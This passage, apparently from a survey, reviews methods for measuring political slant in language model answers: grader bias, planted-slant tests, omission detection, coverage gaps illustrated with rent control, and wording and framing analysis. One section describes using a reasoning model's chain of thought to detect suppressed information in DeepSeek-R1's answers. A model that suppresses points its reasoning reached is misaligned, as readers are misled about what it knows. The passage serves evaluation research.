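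The researchers then tested the graders with a left-leaning text, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. All three graders scored the balanced text left of centre, and their scores for it were closer together than their scores for either of the other texts.

The scoring system may be part of the reason. Five of the ten values count as liberal and five as conservative, and "nuanced pragmatism" appears to be one of the liberal ones, so a text could score further left simply by weighing both sides carefully. Whatever the cause, it makes the models' lean to the left look larger in the main results. Seven of the eight models tested had average scores between about +25 and +39, but these are only 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced text's score.

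Khetan and Khetan conclude that the graders strongly penalise right-leaning text. They may be right, but one text on each side is not enough to show it, because the right-leaning text may have been more extreme.

#### Errors that point in one direction

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found errors that several graders share. The study covered social stereotypes rather than politics, using 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. Four graders decided whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors and informal spelling, or removed punctuation, without changing the content.

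The edits changed verdicts from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse, by up to 120 to 1. At realistic levels of noise, the most stable grader changed at most 1.8% of its decisions, and the least stable up to 12.3%. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a grader can judge a text biased from a single fragment but has to follow the whole text to recognise it as neutral. Three of the four graders each showed the asymmetry, so a majority vote might well have kept it.

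Comparing conditions, as in the Princeton CITP audit, cancels out a grader's constant bias, but the remaining difference is smaller and graders may measure it less consistently. The three graders used by Fu and colleagues agreed closely on the models' starting positions, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.76 for the shift after a model learned both the user's identity and opinion.

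Agreement between graders can also depend on which models' answers they read. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, pairs of graders put open-weight models' answers in the same category (for, neutral or against) 70% to 78% of the time, but closed models' answers only 40% to 58% of the time. Political wording shifted the models' answers regardless of which grader was used, but the measured rate at which open-weight models switched sides in free text ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the grader.

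In a check of 200 answers, the graders' median score correlated with human ratings at 0.85. That is a good result, but all 200 answers came from the open-weight models, on which the graders agreed more. The check does not show how accurate the graders were on the closed models' answers.

### Testing a grader with planted slants

Researchers can test a grader directly by giving it deliberately slanted texts. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had models write partisan summaries of congressional debates, which another model then scored for neutrality. But no human checked how strongly each summary was slanted, so the scores cannot show how well the grader measures the strength of a slant.

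A better test would change texts by known amounts:

1. Write balanced texts on at least several dozen topics, using the standard that the main study will apply. Ask people on both sides to confirm that the texts are balanced.
2. Make several versions of each text with a slant of increasing size, such as 10, 20 and 40 words moved from one side to the other. Use separate versions for loaded terms, missing evidence and missing considerations. Graders often fail to notice the last of these.
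3. Change one feature at a time and keep the rest. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses minimal rewriting of this kind to test graders for other biases.
4. Keep the total length constant. In *BiasScope* (2026), changes in length alone raised graders' error rate by an average of 32.3%, and the increase disappeared when the researchers cut the texts to similar lengths.
5. Make a mirror image of every slanted version, so that each side loses the same number of words or considerations.
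6. Add harmless edits, such as a reworded opening sentence or a few typing errors. The score should stay the same.
7. Ask people who don't know which versions are which to rate a sample, as a check that the planted slants are as strong as intended.
8. Score every version several times, with paired answers in both orders, and use graders from at least two companies. Record which slants all of them miss.
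9. Decide in advance how large a slant the grader must detect, and repeat the test whenever the grader or its instructions change.

Suppose a researcher does this with Answer B, keeping 130 words of argument, and uses a scale from −3 (favours rent control) to +3 (favours ending it). The scores in this table are invented.

| Words for rent control | Words against | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 25 | −2.0 |
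| 85 | 45 | −0.9 |
| 65 | 65 | −0.4 |
| 45 | 85 | −0.3 |
| 25 | 105 | +1.0 |

The grader scores the balanced text as favouring rent control by 0.4 points. Adding 0.4 to every score would correct this offset, but not the grader's uneven response to changes in word count. Moving 20 words to the case for rent control changes the score by 0.5, while moving 20 words to the case against changes it by only 0.1. After this correction, a model that regularly gave opponents 85 words and supporters 45 would still look almost balanced, and a second grader with the same weakness would give the same result.

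## Measuring what an answer leaves out

To find an omission, a researcher has to compare the answer with something outside it, such as a list of considerations, other texts on the subject, or other answers from the same model. A grader cannot quote a missing argument as evidence of slant the way it can quote a loaded word. Answer A on rent control, for example, reads smoothly and gives no sign that it omits the other two benefits.

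### Models often miss deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) provides some early evidence on whether models can detect omissions, though its material isn't political. The test deletes about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gives a model both the original and shortened versions and asks it to list the missing lines. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, where 100% means listing every missing line and no others. It scored 95% on numbers, 87% on poems and only 31% on code.

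The researchers also inserted lines from the Harry Potter books, without deleting anything, and asked three models to find them. The models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. When looking for deletions, the same models had scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code. Part of this difference may arise because a sentence from a children's novel stands out in a block of code even without the original for comparison.

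Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues think models miss deleted lines because attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the other parts, has nothing to pick out where a line has been removed. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also covers only literal deletions, with the original text available.

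### Graders that check only what is present

Some doctors use AI tools that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. A model grader can then check the note against the transcript for problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes to test whether graders notice omissions (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). Each pair had one sound note and one with a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202.

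The researchers tested eight versions of a grader, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the grader gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it read each note once or eight times. They measured how often each version scored the flawed note below its sound counterpart, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The rates were between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

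Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the graders by changing the criteria, the answer format, the number of readings and the wording, and by using software to rewrite the instructions. These changes mostly made a grader flag either more notes of both kinds or fewer of both. The researchers could not mark the gaps, as *AbsenceBench* does, because placing the markers would require finding the omissions first.

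The grader did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one than when it judged whether anything was missing.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, completeness included, eight readings | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, completeness included | 40–42% | 32% |
| Separate steps: list the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
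| One prompt that tells the grader to list and check the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed over 60% of the flawed notes. The single prompt also had an advantage besides its list, because the researchers let the model reason at length before answering, but not in the original eight versions. Another concern is that the method resembles how the researchers built the test, since they also used lists of facts to create the errors. A doctor who did not know which grader was which sided with the separate-step method on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best of the eight versions. That is reassuring, although the doctor was one of the study's authors.

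How well a list of facts detects omissions depends on the rule for using it. One simple method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because almost no real note includes every fact. The share of facts covered still separated flawed notes from their sound counterparts, with a score of 0.82.

### Does the weakness carry over to political text?

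Neither study used political text, so their results may not apply to answers about rent control. A grader might detect omissions better in political answers than in clinical ones, because its training data probably included the main arguments about rent control many times, while a patient's allergy appears only in the transcript. It might also do worse, because the clinical graders had a transcript that contained every missing fact, and a political grader usually has only the question and the answer. OpenAI's grader, for example, scores asymmetric coverage without a reference list, so it has to rely on its training to identify the missing perspectives.

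The weakness probably carries over, but measuring its size would require testing graders on planted omissions. Researchers would need to check every deletion, because the same fact can appear more than once in a text. In the clinical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely 126 times and succeeded 71 times. Most failures occurred because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

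### Total coverage and the gap between sides

Listing the items and checking each one also works for political answers. For every consideration on the reference list, the grader answers a closed question, such as whether the answer mentions that rent control discourages maintenance, and quotes the passage that mentions it. The researcher then calculates coverage separately for each side and subtracts:

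$$\text{Gap} = \frac{\text{covered items in favour}}{\text{all items in favour}} - \frac{\text{covered items against}}{\text{all items against}}$$

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the whole list | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Coverage of the case for rent control | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Coverage of the case against | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Gap between sides | −50 points | 0 |

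The gap in coverage between the two sides shows slant that can't be seen in total coverage, but it should not replace total coverage. An answer that says only that rent control is complicated covers neither side, so its gap is zero, the same as for an answer that covers both sides fully.

Chance alone can produce a large gap in a single answer. Suppose a model has room for six of the eight considerations and picks them at random. It will take three from each side 57% of the time. Otherwise it will take four from one side and two from the other, with either side equally likely to get more, so about one answer in five will have Answer A's gap of −50 points. Over 20 answers, the model's average gap would usually stay within about 14 points of zero, so an average of −50 would be strong evidence of slant.

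Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a mention. An answer might bring up tenants' security only to dismiss it. In the clinical study, both list-based methods failed when a fact no longer appeared in its proper section but remained elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding cited only in the conclusions. For political text, a sensible rule is to count a consideration as covered if a reader could learn from the answer what the claim is and why people make it. Researchers can record dismissed arguments separately.

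### Lists from experts and advocates

The simplest way to get a reference list is to ask people who know the dispute. Housing economists could list the effects of rent control that research supports, and a tenants' union and a landlords' association could each list their best arguments. Economists are better able to exclude false claims, while the two groups know which arguments people on their side use.

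Advocates' arguments are easier to collect from debate websites. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) takes 762 stances on 100 topics from Kialo, where users sort arguments for and against a claim, and adds comments from Reddit. The comments supply everyday language, but some are only loosely related to the argument they are meant to express. Models asked to count the distinct opinions in such material tended to find too many, so a list drafted by a model is likely to repeat the same consideration in different words.

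In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) had this problem with a dataset of machine-written perspectives that people had later reviewed. Only 48% of its samples were free of redundant perspectives before cleaning, and 91% were afterwards. Some overlap remained, so they matched each perspective in an answer to at most one item on the list. Otherwise, a single sentence about tenants' security could get credit for several items.

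Lists written by experts also need checking. Fox and colleagues had considered using clinicians' notes as their standard for a complete note. They checked 98 of these notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts.

### Lists from the public

Experts and advocates may overlook what ordinary people think. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built their reference from the opinions of 1,208 people in the United States, recruited to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey of perceived slant and 45 others on subjects such as work, religion and family.

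Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote a short opinion and read answers from eight models. They rated how well each answer represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and voted on at least ten opinions written by other participants. Software then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4. For a model $M$ and a question $x$,

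$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|} \sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

Here $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints and $|W(x)|$ is how many there are. The term after the summation sign is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint $y$ and 0 otherwise. A model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

The software found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer covered only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position held by 5%. Its coverage would be 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by its share of supporters. On that measure, the answer would score 0.66.

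The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, compared with 0.17 for covering exactly one viewpoint per question. On the weighted score they averaged 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.52 that a model would get by covering the largest group every time. So most of the models often failed to satisfy even the most common viewpoint.

The researchers suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Another possible explanation is that the ratings measure more than coverage. A supporter of rent control might give Answer B a 3 because half of it argues against her, even though it states her view well. The scores also depend on the cut-off. If three members of a group rate an answer 5 and two rate it 2, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missing, even though most of the group feels fully represented. The order of the models did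 not depend much on the cut-off, so it is more reliable than the scores.

The models' ranking did depend on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 questions from the slant survey but last on the other 45 by the weighted score. It also came first in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 100 participants and 30 questions, but DeepSeek V3 did best on the full set of 60.

Wide coverage may even make an answer look less neutral. Across the seven models and 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with the slant survey, models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted to readers (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance, but a vague, centrist answer could plausibly look neutral while leaving out most viewpoints.

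Repeating the survey for each new model would be expensive, so the team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute for the participants. Gemini predicted how a participant would rate a new answer, using that person's written opinion and some of their ratings of other answers. The model scores based on these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those based on human ratings. The written opinion probably helped by giving Gemini something specific to look for in the answer.

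Existing discussions are another source of public opinion. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduced PluralEval in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. The method splits what people have written into small, non-overlapping claims and measures how well a model's answers cover them. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. This fits the earlier result in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, where graders found one side's points missing more often after a user stated an opinion. A coverage score measured without information about the user may therefore be too high for users who mention their views.

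However, people who join discussions are not a random sample, so the list can omit a common view if the people who hold it rarely post.

### Lists from other texts

Researchers can also find what a text omits by comparing it with others on the same subject. A news outlet can slant a story by choosing which events to report, even though each article may look nonpartisan by itself. The software in *All Things Considered* (2023) compares articles about the same story to identify the events that outlets select for partisan reasons, and estimates each article's political leaning at the same time. It did better on both tasks with several articles about a story than with one at a time, and its choice of events agreed reasonably well with human judgment.

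The software still made mistakes. One right-leaning article covered President Biden's call for an assault weapons ban and included an angry Republican response. It correctly labelled the response as a right-leaning event but classified the article as left-leaning, perhaps because so much of the article described Biden's proposals.

For rent control, a researcher could collect 50 articles from outlets on both sides and list every consideration that appears in at least five. This takes little effort, and the researcher doesn't have to invent the items. But the list will lack anything that all the outlets ignore.

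Other texts also show how often people raise each point. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) applied this idea to book reviews in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*. For each book, they grouped the sentences in 1,000 human reviews by what each sentence discussed, then compared model-written reviews with other human reviews. Some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but rare perspectives appeared less often in their reviews than in those by people. Total coverage across many answers can therefore look good even when few readers see some of the points. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how often each point appears.

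### Lists from the model itself

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, sometimes contains a point that its final answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used the chain of thought to look for censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The researchers copied R1's chain of thought word for word into a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. They flagged every case in which R1's actual answer was inconsistent with V3's output.

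An inconsistency suggests that a filter or some other step changed the answer after the reasoning. But V3's outputs also vary by chance, so a careful researcher would generate several answers from the same chain of thought and measure how often they are inconsistent with each other. The method cannot find a consideration missing from both the reasoning and the answer, and it does not work if the company keeps the reasoning secret.

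*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) suggests sampling a model several times to approximate the range of reasonable views. If a model mentions tenants' bargaining power in 12 of 50 answers about rent control, it can evidently produce the point but usually omits it. From this, a developer can infer that the problem is how the model selects points rather than a lack of knowledge.

Using several models makes the list longer, though perhaps not by much. Wigler and Tsfasman developed CHOIR, which repeatedly asks different models for ranked lists and groups the items into concepts. They warn that several models can appear to offer independent perspectives while giving the same familiar answer. A pooled list might still miss viewpoints. In OvertonBench, average coverage was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. A list drawn only from models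 will tend to leave out the same things as the answers it is used to test.

### Summaries of politically mixed news

Omissions are easier to measure in summaries, because a summary can be checked against its source documents. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) grouped news articles by event, so that each group included articles from outlets rated left, centre and right. The study had 13 open-weight models summarise each group and scored the summaries on five measures.

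| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Neutralisation | The share of sentences with a neutral tone |
| Equal fairness | The difference between the most and least represented political leaning |
| Ratio fairness | The mix of leanings in the summary and in the articles |
| Entity coverage | The named people, places and organisations in the articles and in the summary |
| Entity sentiment similarity | The tone towards the most frequent names in the articles and in the summary |

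If two articles come from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, a summary does best on equal fairness by giving each leaning a third of the space, and on ratio fairness by giving 50% to the left and 25% each to the centre and the right.

The models consistently underrepresented the centre and overrepresented partisan content. A measure that compared only left and right could have missed this, because the gap between them is zero when a summary omits the centre and gives left and right equal space. The order of the articles had no significant effect, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones. None of the remedies tested improved entity sentiment.

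These measures capture omitted arguments only indirectly. Huang and colleagues labelled each article by its outlet's overall leaning, but a conservative newspaper can run an article that any liberal would accept. Entity coverage counts names, so if a summary named both a tenants' leader and a landlord, both would count even if it reported only the landlord's argument. Checking each article's main claims against the summary would detect the missing argument, though someone would first have to decide which claims are the main ones.

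### Who writes the list, and how finely

The gap between sides depends heavily on how the list divides the arguments. Two of the four benefits on the rent-control list, protection from sudden increases and predictable housing costs, are quite similar. If a researcher merges them, Answer A covers one of three benefits and its gap grows from −50 to −67 points. Answer B now covers two of three benefits and three of four harms, for a gap of −8 points.

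Someone could also choose items for the list to produce a desired result. If a tenants' group adds four minor benefits that Answer B does not mention, B's coverage of the case for rent control falls to three of eight. Its gap is then −37.5 points, and nearly every short answer will look biased against tenants. To prevent this, researchers can let each side nominate the same number of considerations, have the other side object to duplicates, and fix the list before anyone reads the answers. They can also merge similar items and recalculate the gap to see whether the result holds.

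Arguments that belong to neither side need their own category. For example, a proposal to exempt new buildings from rent control is neither for nor against the policy, so leaving it out does not affect the gap in coverage between the two sides. Researchers can report the coverage of such middle positions separately.

The right list also varies from place to place. In a city that hands out controlled flats through a waiting list, the length of the wait is an obvious item, but a list from another city might not include it. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works that met their criteria for measuring coverage of viewpoints against a human reference, and none that measured it by country or subgroup. We therefore have little evidence about whose views models omit, beyond the general populations in those studies.

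### Weighting the items

Simple coverage counts major and minor considerations equally. A researcher could instead ask supporters and opponents to divide 100 points among their own side's considerations. Suppose supporters of rent control give 50 points to protection from sudden increases, 25 to predictable costs, 15 to bargaining power and 10 to keeping neighbourhoods together. Answer A omits only the two considerations that supporters care about least, so it covers 75% of the case in favour by weight. It still leans against rent control, but its gap shrinks from −50 percentage points to −25.

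People and models can disagree about how much a point matters, so the weights need clear rules. In the clinical study, two models grading the importance of each fact without written criteria had low agreement (kappa 0.18), while a different pair given criteria reached 0.66. Values make political weights harder to agree on than medical ones. A tenant and a landlord, for example, may each understand the other's argument and still rank it last. Reporting the gap with and without weights shows readers how much the weights change it.

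### When leaving something out is right

An answer can have low coverage for good reasons. Someone who asks how to apply for a rent-controlled flat does not need the arguments against rent control. Researchers should score an answer against a reference list only when the request calls for the considerations on that list.

False claims are a harder case. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, whose definition OvertonBench adopts, counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular false claim meets the second condition, so if a quarter of participants believe that vaccines do not work, a model that accurately leaves out their view will get a lower coverage score.

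Before scoring begins, the researcher can have experts check the factual items, then remove any they find to be false. Some items mix facts and values. For example, "Rent control destroys neighbourhoods" contains a prediction about housing and a judgment about which changes count as destruction. The researcher should split this item and have the experts check only the prediction.

### Length limits

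A short answer cannot include everything, so 100% coverage is usually the wrong target. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) used people as the benchmark. On three creative tasks, including thinking of new uses for an object and writing fan fiction, one set of human responses covered about 89% of another set of the same size, while the models tested averaged between 35% and 47%. A researcher studying rent control could ask several well-informed people to write 150-word explanations and compare the model's coverage and gap with theirs.

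Varying the length also shows which considerations a model drops first. Suppose it explains rent control at three lengths, with these invented results:

| Length | Case for | Case against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −50 points |
| 150 words | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −50 points |
| 500 words | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The model can produce all eight considerations, but it drops the benefits first when space is short. A researcher who tested only 500-word answers would find no gap and might conclude that the model selects its points fairly. Users who ask for a quick explanation, however, would mostly read about the drawbacks.

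## Measuring emphasis, wording and the values a text appeals to

A reference list shows which considerations an answer includes, but not how they are presented. Researchers can measure this by counting features of the text, such as hedges and the words devoted to each side.

### What to count in a single answer

Space is the easiest feature to count. The researcher assigns each clause that makes an argument to the side it helps, sets the neutral text aside, and calculates

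$$\text{Space index} = \frac{W_{\text{for}} - W_{\text{against}}}{W_{\text{for}} + W_{\text{against}}}$$

where $W$ is the number of words. The index runs from −1 to +1. Answer A scores (30 − 105) / (30 + 105) = −0.56, and Answer B scores 0. For comparison, an answer that gives one side twice as many words as the other scores 0.33 in that side's favour.

Counting clauses is better than counting sentences, because a sentence such as "Rent control protects tenants, but it also shrinks the supply of housing" contains an argument for each side. An answer with no arguments has no index, since the formula would divide by zero, and researchers should report such answers separately instead of calling them balanced. An index of zero means that both sides get equal space, which is only one possible standard. In the city where 60% of residents support rent control, an answer that divided its space to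 match public opinion would score +0.2.

Several other features need only a short coding rule. For Answer A, two of them look like this:

| | Case for rent control | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 30 | 105 |
| Claims attributed to somebody, as in "supporters say" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claims backed by evidence | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

Researchers can also record which side comes first in a response and which comes last. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory, this order was one of the clearer signs that emphasis had changed.

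The choice of agent, the person or thing that a sentence says is acting, also affects who or what appears responsible. "Rent control shrinks the supply of rental housing" attributes the loss to the policy, "Landlords took homes off the market" attributes the same loss to landlords, and "Homes disappeared from the market" attributes it to no one. For each harm in an answer, a coder can record who or what the sentence presents as its cause, then check whether the answer blames one side more often.

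Loaded terms are harder to count because someone has to decide which terms are loaded. A fixed list of paired terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", gives consistent counts but misses every loaded term not on it.

### How hedges can slant an answer with equal space

A hypothetical Answer C gives each side of the rent-control debate 65 words and three considerations. It qualifies every benefit with "supporters argue" or "may" but states every harm as fact. The space index and the coverage gap are both zero, but a reader would conclude that the harms are certain and the benefits are a matter of opinion.

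Hedges add words, so they can even push the space index in the wrong direction. "Rent control protects sitting tenants from sudden increases" has eight words. "Supporters argue that rent control may protect some sitting tenants from sudden increases" has 13. The second version makes a weaker case for rent control but adds five more words to the supporters' side of the index.

Answer B isn't entirely even either. It says that tenants "can stay in their homes without fear" but that owners "may sell or convert" their buildings, so it asserts a benefit and hedges a harm. This might be a small slant towards rent control, or it might be accurate, since many owners never convert anything. A simple count of hedges can't show which. The researcher could ask experts to rate how well supported each claim is before they see any answers, then count the well-supported claims that the answer hedges and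 the doubtful claims that it states flatly.

These counts are hard to combine into one score because nobody knows how many words should count as much as one hedge. Abboud and colleagues measured five features separately in their legal scenarios about pairs of countries: loaded wording, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, use of legal standards, and who gets the blame. Their control pairs were fictional countries or countries without recent conflicts. Depth of argument often differed even between the controls, where politics can hardly be the reason. The differences linked to real conflicts and tensions appeared mostly in loaded wording and blame. Someone who had measured only depth of argument could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for political bias.

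Abboud and colleagues built on 2024 work by Bang and colleagues that separated what a model says about a political issue from how it says it. Abboud's team credits that work with showing that bias often lies in how the model says it.

### Biased wording in Wikipedia

Most of the categories that researchers use for wording predate chatbots. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) examines how Wikipedia's editors remove bias. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and editors often mention this rule when they explain a change. The researchers extracted 16,819 short edits explained this way from 7,464 articles with disputed neutrality, then sorted a sample of 100 by type.

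| Type | Share of edits | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided terms | 38% | "liberated" to "captured" |
| Entailments (words that imply something extra) | 25% | "murdered" to "killed" |
| Subjective intensifiers | 19% | "fantastic" to "accurate" |
| Assertive verbs (which affect how certain a claim sounds) | 11% | "claimed" to "stated" |
| Hedges | 4% | "a possibly higher standard of living" to "a higher standard of living" |
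| Factive verbs (which presuppose that a claim is true) | 3% | "revealed" to "indicated" |

Recasens and colleagues call one-sided terms and intensifiers "framing bias", a much narrower use of "framing" than Entman's. They call the other four types, 43% of the sample, "epistemological bias". These affect whether a reader believes a claim. A writer can cast doubt on something widely accepted or presuppose something widely rejected. The word "revealed", for example, is biased only when the finding is disputed, so a coder has to know something about the subject.

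The researchers also tested how well people can find the biased word. They took 230 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word, told people that each sentence was biased, and had ten people pick the word responsible. Individuals picked the word the editor had changed only 30% of the time. The most popular choice for each sentence was correct 37% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers' software (34%). Wikipedia's list of words to avoid identified the word in 10% of the sentences.

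These figures understate how well people did, because the only answer counted as correct was the word one editor had changed, and some sentences probably contained more than one biased word. But two people also agreed with each other only 41% of the time. Both people and software had the most trouble with terms that are loaded only within one subject. In a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", both picked "eschew", while the editor had changed "orthodox". A grader that looks for strong language would probably make the same mistake.

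### Facts that bias a story

A text can also be biased without any biased words. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes lexical bias, which comes from the choice of words, from informational bias, which comes from true but tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' feelings about somebody in the news. For example, a Fox News story about Democrats who demanded the release of the Mueller report added that several of them were using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests that the demand was a marketing exercise.

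Fan and colleagues' BASIL dataset covers 100 events between 2010 and 2019, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators who weren't shown the outlet's name marked 1,727 biased passages in the 300 articles, of which 1,249 (72%) were informational and 478 lexical. Lexical bias clustered in the first quarter of an article, while informational bias was spread throughout. Nearly half of the informational bias was inside quotations, so a journalist can slant a story by choosing whom to quote.

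The annotators often disagreed about where the bias was. Two people independently marked each set of three articles. Their overlap, measured by F1 (where 1 means that both marked the same passages), was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. The two then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which matched each person's original marks much better (0.70 and 0.56). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussions worked, though some of the increase is automatic because the final labels came from the same two people.

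When both annotators marked the same passage, they nearly always agreed on whom it was about (kappa 0.92) and whether it was positive or negative (kappa 0.84). The main difficulty is therefore noticing a biased passage. Researchers studying model answers may get more reliable results if they first split the text into claims and ask raters about each one, instead of asking raters to find the bias.

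The discussions also showed that annotators sometimes mistakenly marked a plain fact, such as a politician's support for an anti-abortion law, as negative because they disliked the policy. To decide whether a detail was relevant or slanted, they checked the other two articles about the event. If another outlet had included the same detail, the detail probably belonged in the story. Researchers could apply this check to answers from several models, but it would miss a bias that all the models share.

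Standard word lists can miss nearly all the loaded terms in a text. Fan and colleagues tried two such lists on the sentences with lexical bias in BASIL, and each found less than 1% of the biased words. BERT, a small language model from that period, found 29%. Current models should do better, but the lists have not changed.

These proportions come from American news and may not apply to chatbots. Companies train their models to avoid inflammatory language, so lexical bias could be even rarer in model answers. Informational bias would then be the larger problem.

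### Frame classification

Researchers can record which aspect of an issue a text discusses instead of looking for bias. In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) proposed general dimensions, such as economics, that apply to any policy, with frames for particular issues nested inside them. The shared dimensions let researchers compare coverage of smoking with coverage of immigration. The coding rules are in the *Policy Frames Codebook*, written for US newspaper coverage of six issues, including gun control and capital punishment.

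Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) used these dimensions to label news articles in *The Media Frames Corpus*. Pairs of annotators chose the main frame of each article and discussed their disagreements. On 300 immigration articles, different pairs reached an alpha of 0.78, far better than the 0.40 that experts reached when they labelled sentences as biased or not. However, the 0.78 overstates agreement, because the second pair reconsidered only the articles on which the first pair had initially disagreed, and could see the first pair's choices. All the other articles counted as agreement.

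Software can now do much of this labelling. *Retain or Reframe?* (2025) introduces a classifier that identifies frames in both news articles and readers' comments, to test whether the comments keep the article's frame. The same comparison would be useful for a model's summaries. If a newspaper article presents rent control mainly as a question of fairness and the model's summary presents it mainly as one of economics, the model has changed the frame, even if every sentence is accurate.

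A frame label does not show which side a text favours. "Rent control makes housing costs predictable" and "rent control shrinks the supply of housing" are both economic arguments, so a classifier would give them the same label. Researchers also need to record which side each argument supports. They might then find that a model's arguments against rent control are economic while its arguments for it appeal to sympathy for tenants, which could make the case against rent control seem more scientific.

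### Which topics become more common after training

Some patterns of emphasis are visible only across many answers. A model that recommends solar power in one answer has not neglected nuclear power, but it may have if it recommends solar power in 98 of 100 answers.

Researchers can study this by controlling the source material. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin gave seven models sets of opinions on 31 topics and had them write a total of 10,850 news articles. Neutral articles were rare even when the opinions were balanced, and the articles tended to lean left. Models amplified their preferred view when it was in the minority and otherwise followed the majority. Because the researcher knows the mix of opinions each model received, there is less need to argue about the zero point. An article's space index should be close to that of its source material.

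In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured how post-training changes the topics a model brings up. Post-training is the further training companies give a base model, which has only learned to predict text, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Peter and colleagues compared models before and after post-training in eight open families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They wrote 64 versions of a request to describe, in a sentence, the best or most promising solution to climate change, and collected 50 answers to each version from every model. With four commercial models and one specialised climate model, this gave 92,800 answers.

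GPT-5-mini extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand and partly with software. In a manual check, 89% of the terms were in the right topic. For each topic, the researchers then estimated the probability $p$ that an answer mentions it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{post}} X_{\text{post}} + \beta_{\text{large}} X_{\text{large}} + \gamma_{\text{family}} + \delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

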